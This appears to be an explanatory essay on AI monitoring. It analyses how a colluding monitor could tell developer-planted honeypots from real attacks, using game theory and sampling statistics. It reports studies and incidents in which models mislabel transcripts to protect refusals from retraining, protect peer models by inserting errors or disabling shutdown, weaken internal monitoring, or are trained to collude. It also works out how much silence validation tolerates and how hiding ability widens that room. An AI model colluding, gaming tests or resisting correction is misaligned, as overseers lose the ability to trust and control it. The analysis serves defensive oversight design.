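# The selectivity dilemma facing a colluding AI monitor

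## What a colluding monitor is and the problem it faces

AI companies now let their models work as agents that write and run code, operate software and send messages for long stretches without direct human supervision. Other AI models, called monitors, do much of the checking. A monitor reads what an agent has produced and rates how suspicious it looks, and people step in when the rating is high. A colluding monitor is one that takes the side of the agent it checks. According to the selectivity dilemma, an argument from recent research on monitors that their developers do not trust, such a monitor must stay silent about real misbehaviour to help the agent, but must keep reporting the fake misbehaviour that its developer plants as a test in order to remain in service.

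The *acting model* is the AI model that does the work. The *monitor* is the AI model that reads the acting model's outputs and gives each one a suspicion score. An *attack* is a harmful output that the acting model produces on purpose, such as code with a security hole that is deliberate and not a bug.

### Why one model watches another

The most obvious reason is volume. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which many AI agents coordinated faster than people could follow. Inc. Russia reported that he found it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI, because there was too much data.

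OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use models to monitor the agents that work inside their own companies, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares what the three have disclosed. A Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitor of March 2026. It ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, read each session after it ended and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI has since added probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and human responders who receive the alerts, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic's August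 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

Each of these chains ends with people who have limited time. Diario TI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found human review at Anthropic running days late.

A developer who needs a model to do the monitoring must still choose which one. An older, weaker model is easier to trust because it is less capable of scheming, but it may not understand what it reads. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger et al., 2026) notes that a sufficiently capable acting model can exploit this gap in capability and do things that a weak monitor cannot judge. The natural way to close the gap is to use a second copy of the acting model as the monitor. Developers also use models that fall between these two options.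 When Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it was using Claude Opus 4.5, the model's immediate predecessor, to automatically monitor its internal coding agents.

### Why a developer may not trust a capable monitor

A copy of the acting model understands everything the acting model does, but it was trained the same way, so whatever has gone wrong in one has presumably gone wrong in the other. An *untrusted monitor* is a monitor capable enough that its developer cannot rule out that it would side with the model it watches. Such a monitor may be perfectly honest, but its developer can't be sure.

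The worry has some experimental support. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the judge, in one sentence of the prompt, that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then returned the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 calls. When the researchers attached this consequence to the opposite label instead, the rate fell to 16.7% on the same transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. Some judges acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning but still mislabelled the transcript because of how the correct label would be used.

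Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and picked 18 transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally weighty, namely distress in AI systems and mass surveillance, so these rates are no guide to ordinary monitoring. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of calls in the same set-up. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 6.7%, with most of its calls ending in no valid label. But the comparison within a single model still holds, because the transcripts stayed the same while the labels changed with their expected use. A developer who relies on such labels therefore depends on how the judge model evaluates the developer's plans, as well as on how accurately it can classify transcripts.

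### Collusion, honest error and bias

A monitor *colludes* when it knowingly scores a real attack as harmless to help the acting model. Rivera and colleagues use nearly the same definition, in which the monitor recognises misbehaviour but reports it as acceptable so that it escapes oversight. The two models need not have agreed on anything beforehand.

The word "knowingly" matters here because a monitor can also miss an attack by mistake. The *honest miss rate* is the share of attacks that a monitor doing its best would still miss, and it can be very high. In one part of their study, Rivera and colleagues showed untampered models a set of answers that sabotaged AI safety research by recommending the worse option. The models approved 71–79% of them, because the items were hard and not because the models were colluding. To exclude such misses, the researchers counted an approval as collusive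 only when the monitor's written reasoning had identified the sabotage. A developer who has only the suspicion score cannot tell collusion from an honest miss.

Monitors can also miss attacks because of bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as something they have just done. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. The effect was strongest for actions the model had actually generated and much weaker for fixed examples from elsewhere. It largely disappeared when the same action came from a user in a new conversation, and telling the model that it was the author did little to bring it back. Khullar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely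 to have the same causes as deliberate collusion.

This bias still matters for the argument. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, which make a monitor with the bias look better than it is in use. So a monitor can do well in tests and badly in use without any intention behind the difference.

### Honeypots and audits

A developer who cannot see a monitor's intentions can still check its behaviour using *honeypots*, which are fake attacks that the developer has planted and so already knows to be attacks. *Upfront validation* means testing a monitor on honeypots before it goes into use. If the monitor gives a honeypot a low suspicion score, the developer knows that something is wrong, but not yet whether it is collusion or a mistake.

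OpenAI ran a related test in the autumn of 2026. It replayed the recorded activity from the July incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, with the new monitoring in place. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face. As with a honeypot, OpenAI knew the right answer beforehand, but this attack was real. Because the test covered only one well-known case, it reveals little about how often a monitor errs.

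For its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested something closer to this situation. It built several small sets of honeypots in which a misaligned model, acting as monitor, might overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, but the samples were small and the grading was largely automated, using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same family.

An *audit* is a trusted and costly examination of one output, usually by people. Unlike honeypots, which are fake, audits can examine real outputs. The *audit budget* is the number of outputs that the developer can audit in a given period. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that its models had already scored. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that do not depend on the scores. If people read only what the monitor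 marks as suspicious, a colluding monitor can hide an output from them by not marking it. The researchers found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering, though they had read only a handful of transcripts from one of the evaluations, a test of covert sabotage called SHADE-Arena.

### The argument

A colluding monitor tries to help the acting model while staying in service. If it scores everything as harmless, it misses the honeypots too, and the developer discards it before it sees a real attack. Scoring everything honestly gets it through validation, but it then exposes the attack it was supposed to conceal. It therefore has to distinguish real attacks from honeypots, one output at a time and without labels, and give the attacks low scores and the honeypots high ones. It can make few mistakes, because mistaking a honeypot for a real attack counts against it as a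 miss, and mistaking a real attack for a honeypot exposes the acting model.

Two rates describe how well a monitor manages this. The *attack pass rate*, *s*, is the share of real attacks that the monitor lets through. The *honeypot miss rate*, *f*, is the share of honeypots that it lets through. *Selectivity* is the degree to which *s* exceeds *f*. An honest monitor has almost no selectivity if the honeypots are about as hard to spot as the real attacks. If the real attacks are subtler, an honest monitor's *s* will also exceed its *f*, and from outside it will look somewhat like a colluding monitor. The developer can measure *f* directly because it planted the honeypots. Nobody knows how many real attacks there were, so the developer can learn *s* only from audits or from the damage.

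### A running example

Suppose an acting model produces 10,000 outputs a day and the developer can audit 100 of them, or 1%. Before deployment, the developer tested the monitor on 300 honeypots. An honest monitor would miss 1% of attacks. The acting model is trying to get ten attacks past the monitor. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

These assumptions favour the developer. In Rivera and colleagues' experiments, two untampered open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, missed 18% and 25% of the misbehaviour in the four main test categories, partly because the question format was unfamiliar. A 1% miss rate for an honest monitor assumes a far better monitor or far more obvious attacks. The assumed audit budget is also generous. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, and it does so with an automated system, which costs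 much less than a person's time.

With an honest monitor, each of the acting model's attacks has a 1% chance of getting through, so ten attempts yield 0.1 successes on average. To get ten attacks through, the model would need about a thousand attempts, and the monitor would flag about 990 of them, so the model needs an accomplice.

The honest monitor also misses 1% of the 300 honeypots in validation, which is three on average and occasionally five or six. A developer who rejected every monitor that missed even one honeypot would reject nearly all the honest ones, so the developer tolerates a certain number of misses, called the *slack*. A colluding monitor can hide some of its own misses in the slack. It has to let through all or nearly all of the ten attacks while keeping its honeypot misses close to the honest monitor's average of three.

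### Whether it would and whether it could

It is easy to confuse the question of whether a monitor would want to collude with the question of whether it could do so unexposed. ("Want" is shorthand here for a stable tendency in what the model does. It implies nothing about an inner life.)

Evidence is mixed on whether models are inclined to collude. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that all the models it covers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted in experiments to protect another model without being asked, for example by slipping errors into their answers or disabling a shutdown process. The rates reached 99% in some conditions, and the models protected even those that had been uncooperative. Outside experiments, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine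 coding work. The company has no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. However, Anthropic judged collusion unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model showed effectively no preference for its own work when grading it. Rivera and colleagues had to train their models to collude because the original models did not.

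None of this shows that a monitor could collude without being caught. The judges that Lynch and colleagues studied mislabelled transcripts whose correct labels the researchers knew. Used as honeypots, those transcripts would have exposed Mythos Preview within a few calls. The monitors that Rivera and colleagues trained to collude approved about 91% of the prepared misbehaviour in the main test categories, so a developer who happened to plant honeypots of those kinds would never have deployed those monitors. Both groups of models were inclined to collude but failed to distinguish tests from real outputs. The judges' labels did change with the stated consequence, so their behaviour can depend on context. However, the researchers had spelled out that consequence in the prompt, whereas a colluding monitor would have to work out for itself which outputs are real.

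The selectivity dilemma concerns only this ability. It is about how reliably a monitor that wants to collude would have to tell real cases from planted ones. This is a convenient starting point for a developer, who can measure a model's score on 300 honeypots much more easily than its motives.

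## The game between developer, attacker and monitor

A monitor's ability to collude without being caught depends partly on what the developer and the acting model do, and each of the three anticipates the others' choices. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, describes them by listing the players, what each one knows, the order in which they move and what each outcome is worth to them.

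### Players, moves and payoffs

The developer knows which outputs are honeypots and sees every suspicion score, but doesn't know whether any of the other outputs are attacks. The acting model knows which outputs are its own attacks but knows nothing about the honeypots. The monitor reads every output without knowing who wrote it. A capable monitor can tell that code that opens a back door is harmful, but it can't tell from the code alone whether the acting model wrote it to do damage or the developer wrote it as a test.

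The developer moves first by writing the honeypots and deciding how many misses to tolerate. The monitor scores the honeypots, and the developer either deploys the monitor or discards it. Then the acting model decides whether to attack, the monitor scores its outputs, and the developer investigates the flagged outputs and a few unflagged ones. The developer can also keep planting honeypots after deployment. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that the monitor can't tell testing from real use, so it receives the 300 honeypots and ten attacks of the running example mixed together in random order.

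Suppose also that the acting model and the monitor share an aim, so a single number gives the points for both. The points in this table are invented.

| The output is | Monitor flags it | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| a real attack | colluding side −20, developer −1 | colluding side +40, developer −100 |
| a honeypot | 0 for both | colluding side −5, developer +5 |
| ordinary work | colluding side 0, developer −1 | 0 for both |

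The developer loses one point whenever it has to investigate an output that it did not plant. When the monitor misses a honeypot, the colluding side loses five points because the monitor is closer to removal, and the developer gains five because it has learned something about its monitor. The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, because the developer loses a point on a false alarm about ordinary work but the colluding side gains nothing.

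### Four ways to play the monitor

An honest monitor flags everything that looks harmful to it. A monitor can also flag nothing, stay silent at random (for example by tossing a coin each time it recognises something harmful), or stay silent selectively, on the attacks but not on the honeypots. The next table applies the invented points to the running example, which has an honest miss rate of 1%.

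| Strategy | Honeypots missed, of 300 | Attacks let through, of 10 | Points for the colluding side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything suspicious | 3 | 0.1 | −209 |
| Flag nothing | 300 | 10 | −1,100 |
| Stay silent on a random half | about 152 | about 5 | −655 |
| Stay silent on attacks only | 3 | 10 | +385 |

The coin-tossing monitor scores exactly halfway between the monitor that flags everything suspicious and the one that flags nothing. Flagging at any other random rate gives a weighted average of those two scores, so with these payoffs randomising never beats the better of the two.

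The acting model can also choose not to attack. The colluding side then loses 15 points for the three honeypots that even an honest monitor misses. That is better than every row except the last, so an acting model whose monitor cannot select does best by not attacking.

A real developer would more likely set a cutoff for misses than a fixed penalty for each one, so a monitor could let some harmful outputs through without exceeding it. Suppose the monitor stays silent on a random 2% of the harmful outputs it recognises. It then misses about nine of the 300 honeypots instead of three, which a lenient developer might attribute to error. But it lets through only 0.3 of the ten attacks on average, up from 0.1. To have an even chance of letting all ten through, a monitor that stays silent at random would have to pass 93% of all harmful outputs, and it would miss about 280 honeypots.

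### Why silence without information gains nothing

The same limit applies to any rule the monitor might follow, however clever. Let *x* stand for everything that the monitor can observe about an output, including its content, its style and the moment at which it arrives. A strategy is then a rule *r*(*x*) that gives the probability of staying silent for each *x*. The attack pass rate is the average of this rule over the attacks, and the honeypot miss rate is its average over the honeypots:

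*s* = Σ P(*x* | attack) · *r*(*x*)

*f* = Σ P(*x* | honeypot) · *r*(*x*)

Suppose nothing the monitor can observe distinguishes attacks from honeypots, so P(*x* | attack) = P(*x* | honeypot) for every *x*. The two sums then agree term by term, and *s* = *f* whatever rule the monitor uses. A more intelligent monitor does no better, because there is no difference for it to detect. *s* and *f* are expected rates, so the actual shares may differ by chance when there are only ten attacks, but the monitor can't rely on this.

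A monitor in this position has only the base rate to go on. Of the 310 harmful outputs, ten are attacks and 300 are honeypots, so any one of them has a 3.2% chance of being an attack. Staying silent benefits the monitor on average only if it gains more than thirty times as much from silence on an attack as it loses by missing a honeypot. In the payoff table, it gains 60 points (from −20 to +40) and loses 5, a ratio of twelve, so it does worse on average by staying silent. The developer can lower the expected value of silence further by planting more honeypots.

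No developer can count on perfect resemblance. If the two kinds of output differ in any way the monitor can observe, some rule will push *s* above *f*. How far *s* rises above *f* depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one origin over the other.

### Inspection as a test against an opponent

Game theorists have studied a similar problem, the inspection game, since they began to analyse arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines it as a game in which an inspectorate checks whether an operator follows rules that the operator may have an interest in breaking. The inspectorate can check only part of what the operator does. Examples include verification of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and ticket inspection on trains. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish these games from quality control, such as testing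 a sample of light bulbs for faults, in which no adversary acts strategically.

An inspection resembles a statistical hypothesis test. The inspector starts from the hypothesis that the operator behaved legally, looks at an imperfect measurement, and decides whether to raise an alarm. It can err by accusing an innocent operator or by missing a violation. In ordinary statistics the truth is fixed, though unknown. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) points out that in an inspection the operator chooses which hypothesis is true. The operator also chooses how the measurements are distributed if it breaks the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, also treats inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing, and calls it a game because the party being inspected can manipulate the data if it has something to hide.

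A developer who validates a monitor is running a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the monitor is honest, and the data are its hits and misses on the honeypots. A colluding monitor can shape these data by choosing how many honeypots to miss. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) formalizes this kind of test as a game. The attacker picks a distribution from a given set, and the defender sees a sequence of *n* observations. The defender chooses a rule that assigns each possible sequence a probability of raising the alarm, and the rule must keep the probability of a false alarm at or below a limit, ε. In the running example, *n* is 300, a false alarm means rejecting an honest monitor that misses 1% of attacks, and ε is the highest risk of this that the developer accepts. The smaller ε is, the more misses the developer has to tolerate.

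The monitor also runs a test, in which it judges whether the acting model or the developer wrote each harmful output. In this test, the developer shapes the data by making honeypots resemble attacks. If the monitor cannot tell the two apart at all, *s* equals *f*.

Honeypots also need to arrive unpredictably. If a developer planted them every Monday morning, the time of arrival would be a useful component of *x* for the monitor. Rothenstein and Zamir model a factory that can start polluting at any moment in a fixed period and an inspector who has one unannounced visit. If the factory always started at the same time, the inspector would come just afterwards, so the factory would do better to start a little later. The factory could exploit a fixed inspection time in the same way, so both sides have to randomise. Even if the inspector makes no errors, the pollution goes undetected for 37% of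 the period on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, their formula gives 45%.

Avenhaus and colleagues describe how an inspector can act as a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A developer can do the same by stating publicly that it plants honeypots and how many misses it tolerates, while keeping secret only which outputs are honeypots.

These models allow for inspectors who make errors, but not for inspectors who err on purpose to help one side. A developer who relies on an untrusted monitor faces that possibility, because the monitor may be colluding with the operator. Economists have studied this problem with human monitors.

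### Rahman's contract

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for monitors whose work nobody else can observe. The 2010 draft opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the till herself and hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count the money either. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he will report mismatches without counting, and a bonus for clean nights fails in the same way.

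In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage until he has counted the money. Rahman lists several real examples. American airport security, for instance, superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and clients of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mix in images whose quality they already know.

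In a second example, Friday is a worker and Robinson is the monitor. Working costs Friday one dollar's worth of effort, and monitoring costs Robinson the same. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked. If he rests, his observation is no more informative than a coin toss. The owner asks Friday to work with probability μ and otherwise to shirk, without telling Robinson which. Independently, the owner asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ. The table gives the payments for days when the owner has asked Robinson to monitor, with dollar amounts for μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2. On other days the owner pays nobody.

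| Robinson reports that | Owner had asked Friday to work | Owner had asked Friday to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Friday worked | Robinson 1/μ = $1.11; Friday 1/σ = $5 | nothing to either |
| Friday shirked | nothing to either | Robinson 1/(1 − μ) = $10; Friday nothing |

If Robinson monitors and reports truthfully, he expects 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2. If he rests, he saves a dollar's worth of effort but has to guess what Friday did. He expects 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 from guessing that Friday worked, and 0.1 × $10 = $1 from guessing that he shirked. Counting the saved effort, either guess leaves Robinson with $2, so he gains nothing by resting, and slightly higher payments would make monitoring strictly better. When the owner asks Friday to work, Friday expects 0.2 × $5 = $1, which just covers his effort.

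Robinson earns ten dollars for catching Friday because the owner asks Friday to shirk only one day in ten. If the owner asked only one day in a hundred, the payment would have to be a hundred dollars. Rahman concedes that real payments may have an upper limit, which would limit how rare the owner can make these requests. An AI developer faces the same trade-off. Its main sanction is to withdraw the monitor, which is only a limited loss to a colluding monitor, so the developer has to compensate by using more honeypots.

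### Who knows which cases are tests

Rahman acknowledges that his contract is not collusion-proof. Friday, the worker, knows what the owner asked him to do. If he tells Robinson, the monitor, then Robinson can give the right answer without monitoring, and both can idle and collect their pay. Rahman notes that Friday might still keep the information to himself, since nothing in the contract forces Robinson to act on it. He also gives amended payments under which Friday gains nothing by telling Robinson the truth for free, but no payments can stop Robinson from buying the information. He adds that the owner could make the scheme collusion-proof by using a second worker.

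This weakness comes from the way the owner runs the test. Friday does the shirking, so he has to know about it. An AI developer writes the honeypots itself, as Ann takes the money herself, without involving the acting model. The model therefore doesn't know which they are and can't point them out to the monitor. The acting model may well be the best available author of realistic attacks, but if the developer asks it to write the honeypots, it will know about them, as Friday knows about the shirking, and the developer will lose this advantage.

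Honeypots that the developer wrote alone give only partial protection, because the acting model can still identify its own attacks. If the monitor could identify them too, it could infer that any other harmful-looking output was a honeypot or an accident. The result that *s* equals *f* therefore assumes that the attacks carry no mark that the monitor can recognise.

Rahman's contract is also designed for monitors who want to avoid effort, not for monitors who collude. Bob and Robinson don't care whether money is missing or Friday is idle, so a modest payment for accuracy is enough to make them check. A colluding AI monitor may already read every output carefully. Rewarding it for correct answers works only if it values the reward more than the attack's success.

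### Bribes and secret wages

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a monitor who can take bribes from the agent he watches. The agent, such as a factory that might dump waste, chooses whether to commit a crime, and the monitor sees what it does. If the monitor reports the crime, the agent pays a penalty, *k*, which is larger than its gain from the crime. The agent can offer the monitor a bribe to destroy the evidence. The principal, who employs the monitor, detects a false report with probability *q* and then dismisses the monitor, who loses a wage of *w*. A false report therefore costs the monitor *qw* on average, so he accepts only a bribe larger than that.

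Suppose the crime brings in 40, the penalty is 100 and the principal detects one false report in five (*q* = 0.2). If every monitor earns the same known wage *w*, the agent offers a bribe slightly above *qw*. To make crime unprofitable, the principal has to raise *qw* to 40, which takes a wage of 200.

Now suppose that the principal pays 200 to 40% of the monitors and nothing to the rest, and that agents can't tell which monitor they are facing. ("Wage" here means whatever the monitor would lose if dismissed.) An agent who offers a token bribe succeeds with the 60% who have nothing to lose, but the other 40% report it, which costs the agent 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average. An agent who offers enough to satisfy every monitor pays about 40. Either cost cancels the gain from the crime, and the average wage has fallen from 200 to 80. The optimal scheme spreads wages over a range and lowers the average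 to about 47. In general, Ortner and Chassang find that random wages save more than half the cost if the penalty is at least twice the gain from the crime.

They compare the well-paid group to an elite class of monitors who are harder to corrupt. They cite a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

The savings from random wages depend on what agents already don't know about monitors. Real monitors have scruples of varying strength, which Ortner and Chassang represent as a private cost of making a false report, in addition to the risk of losing the wage. Random wages still help if weak scruples are more common than strong ones. But they do harm if stronger scruples are more common than weaker ones throughout the range from zero to *k* (formally, if the cumulative distribution of the private cost is strictly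 convex there). In that case, a monitor's chance of accepting rises increasingly fast as the bribe grows relative to the expected loss of wages. An agent who doesn't know the wage gains more from the chance of meeting a badly paid monitor than it loses from the chance of meeting a well-paid one, so the principal does better by paying all monitors the same wage.

Ortner and Chassang show that a principal who doesn't know how scruples are distributed can't find out by trying both schemes and counting the reports of crime. Reports may fall because there is less crime or because more monitors are taking bribes, and a rise or fall in reports can accompany either more or less crime. Similarly, a developer who replaces its monitor and then sees fewer flags can't tell from the count whether there are fewer attacks or more collusion. Honeypots help because the developer knows how many it planted.

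### A monitor that needs no bribe

How much of this applies to AI models depends on whether the monitor needs persuading to collude. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the private cost of a false report is never below zero, so every monitor would rather tell the truth unless someone makes it worthwhile to lie. A bribe can do that, and so can a threat of retaliation, which *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers. Both are ways to influence a monitor who would otherwise report.

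A monitor that shares the acting model's aim gains from the false report itself, so its private cost is negative. If that gain exceeds *qw*, the monitor stays silent without a bribe. The two models then have nothing to negotiate, so a secret wage cannot work by disrupting their negotiation, and the savings that Ortner and Chassang calculate do not carry over.

A real model's private cost may be positive or negative, and the sign probably varies between models and between cases. The judges that Lynch and colleagues tested mislabelled transcripts even though no other model had offered them anything, which looks like a negative private cost. But Rivera and colleagues had to train their models to collude, which suggests a positive one.

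The expected loss, *qw*, still matters when there is no bribe. For a missed honeypot, *q* is 1, since the developer always finds out. For a real attack, *q* is the chance, possibly small, that an audit or the damage itself reveals the monitor's silence. The wage, *w*, becomes whatever staying in service is worth to the monitor. If the monitor cares only about helping the acting model, *w* is the value of the attacks it could still cover up later. The developer therefore can't set *w* directly, as an employer sets a salary, but can only influence it, for example through how long it keeps a monitor and what it lets the monitor watch.

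The uncertainty that random wages create for the agent does carry over, in a different form. The acting model has to decide whether to attack before it knows how the monitor will score the output. If the developer sometimes assigns a trusted monitor, and the acting model can't tell when, every attack risks being caught even if all the other monitors would collude. With the figures used above, a gain of 40 and a penalty of 100, assigning a trusted monitor to 40% of the outputs would make attacks unprofitable. This assumes, as Ortner and Chassang do, that the criminal keeps the gain even when punished. If a stopped attack gains nothing, 40/140, or about 29%, is enough.

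Both percentages hold only if the trusted monitor catches every attack it reviews. If that monitor is an older, weaker model that catches only half the attacks, the developer has to assign it 57% of the outputs instead of 29%.

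## What tests before deployment demand of the monitor

Before deployment, the developer in the running example shows the monitor 300 honeypots and must decide how many misses to tolerate. Factories make the same kind of decision when they inspect deliveries from suppliers. The developer can use the same statistics to work out how rarely a colluding monitor must miss honeypots to pass, and how much a pass proves.

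### Validation as acceptance sampling

In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a random sample from a batch, counts the defective items and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on that count. The US military first used the method on bullets during the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military could not test every one it meant to ship, but shipping them all untested would have risked failures in battle.

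A sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size *n* and the acceptance number *c*. The inspector rejects the batch if the sample contains more than *c* defects, as NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* explains. For a monitor, *n* is the number of honeypots, a defect is a missed honeypot, and *c* is the slack. If the monitor misses each honeypot with probability *f*, independently of the others, a formula from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives its chance of passing:

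P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *f*ⁱ · (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *c*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *n* honeypots the monitor misses, so each term is the chance of exactly *i* misses.

An inspector who checks only part of a batch risks two errors. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. Inspectors commonly set these at 5% and 10%, respectively. For a developer, the first error means discarding an honest monitor and the second means deploying a colluding one.

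Small samples distinguish poorly between good and bad batches. The UN food agency's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, published for the food trade, includes a plan that tests 50 items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most two are defective. The plan accepts at least 95% of batches in which 1.5% of the items are defective, but it also accepts 10% of batches in which 10.3% are.

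### A rule that allows no misses

The strictest plan sets *c* to zero. The monitor flags each honeypot with probability 1 − *f*, so it flags all *n* with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a colluding monitor needs a 95% chance of passing. With 300 honeypots, (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ must be at least 0.95, so its miss rate *f* can be at most about 0.017%, or one in roughly 5,850 honeypots. A monitor that missed one in a thousand would pass only 74% of the time.

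The developer has to infer the miss rate from the result. After a clean result, it can rule out only the miss rates that would have made that result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the value of *f* at which (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 1%. With *n* in place of 300, the limit is about 3/*n*, because *n* · ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small.

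Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, if there were more than 30 patients. Catching every one of 30 honeypots would not rule out a miss rate of up to about 10%, which is one reason Anthropic could not conclude much from its small honeypot sets for Claude Opus 4.6.

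The figures of 0.017% and 1% differ because a monitor with the lower miss rate gets a clean result 95% of the time, while a monitor with the higher one gets it 5% of the time. The odds of passing are even at a miss rate of about 0.23%. The higher figure is about 58 times the lower one (ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95), and this ratio stays almost the same however many honeypots the developer uses. With 3,000 honeypots, both figures would be ten times smaller. To have a 95% chance of passing, a colluding monitor therefore has to be far more accurate than a clean result can prove it to be.

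The upper limit is also a poor guess at the actual miss rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe it as a worst case and propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when *n* trials produce no failures, which gives 0.13% for 300 honeypots. Their estimate suits a hospital comparing two procedures. A developer who suspects an adversary has more reason to consider the worst case, because a colluding monitor may miss as many honeypots as it estimates it can without being caught.

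All these figures assume that the 300 honeypots are independent tests. If the developer wrote 30 scenarios and made ten close variants of each, a monitor might score all ten variants alike. The developer would then, in effect, have run only 30 tests, and a clean result would not rule out miss rates of up to almost 10%.

Varying the attacks also makes a clean result less informative about each kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. With ten kinds of attack and 30 honeypots for each, a clean result limits the overall miss rate to 1% but the rate for any single kind only to about 10%. The monitor could therefore miss or deliberately hide one kind of attack at a rate well above the overall limit. Setting a separate limit for each kind would address this, but FAO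 warns that every additional test is another chance to reject a good product. An honest monitor with a 1% miss rate would miss at most one of 30 honeypots 96% of the time, but it would meet that limit for all ten kinds only 69% of the time.

### Honest error and slack

An honest monitor that misses 1% of honeypots has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of catching all 300, so a rule that allows no misses would reject about 95% of such monitors. The next table shows what happens as the developer allows more misses, again assuming that misses are independent.

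| Misses tolerated, of 300 | Honest monitors that pass | Total miss rate that passes 95% of the time | Total miss rate that passes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.017% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.46% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 97% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

Six misses is the lowest limit that keeps the producer's risk under the customary 5%, since a limit of five would pass only 92% of honest monitors. But a limit of six also passes, with 95% probability, any monitor whose total miss rate is about 1.1%. A colluding monitor that honestly overlooks 1% of honeypots can therefore deliberately stay silent on about another 0.1%, which means it can mistake roughly one in a thousand of the honeypots it recognises as harmful for a real attack. That rate is six times the 0.017% allowed to a monitor with no honest errors under the strictest rule, but it adds only 0.3 misses on average over the whole test.

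The allowance is so small because the developer fitted the limit closely to the honest monitor. A colluding monitor has more room in three situations.

A colluding monitor may accept worse odds of passing. The monitor described earlier, which stays silent on a random 2% of the harmful outputs it recognises, misses about 3% of all harmful outputs. It stays within six misses about one time in five. Those odds may be enough for a monitor that expects other chances or has little to lose from rejection.

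The monitor may also be better at detection than the developer thinks. Suppose the developer expects honest monitors to miss 1%, but this one would miss only 0.1% if it tried. It can then stay silent on about one in a hundred of the honeypots it recognises, ten times the previous allowance, and still pass 95% of the time. The allowance depends on the miss rate the developer expects from honest monitors, so a monitor that has concealed some of its ability can stay silent more often.

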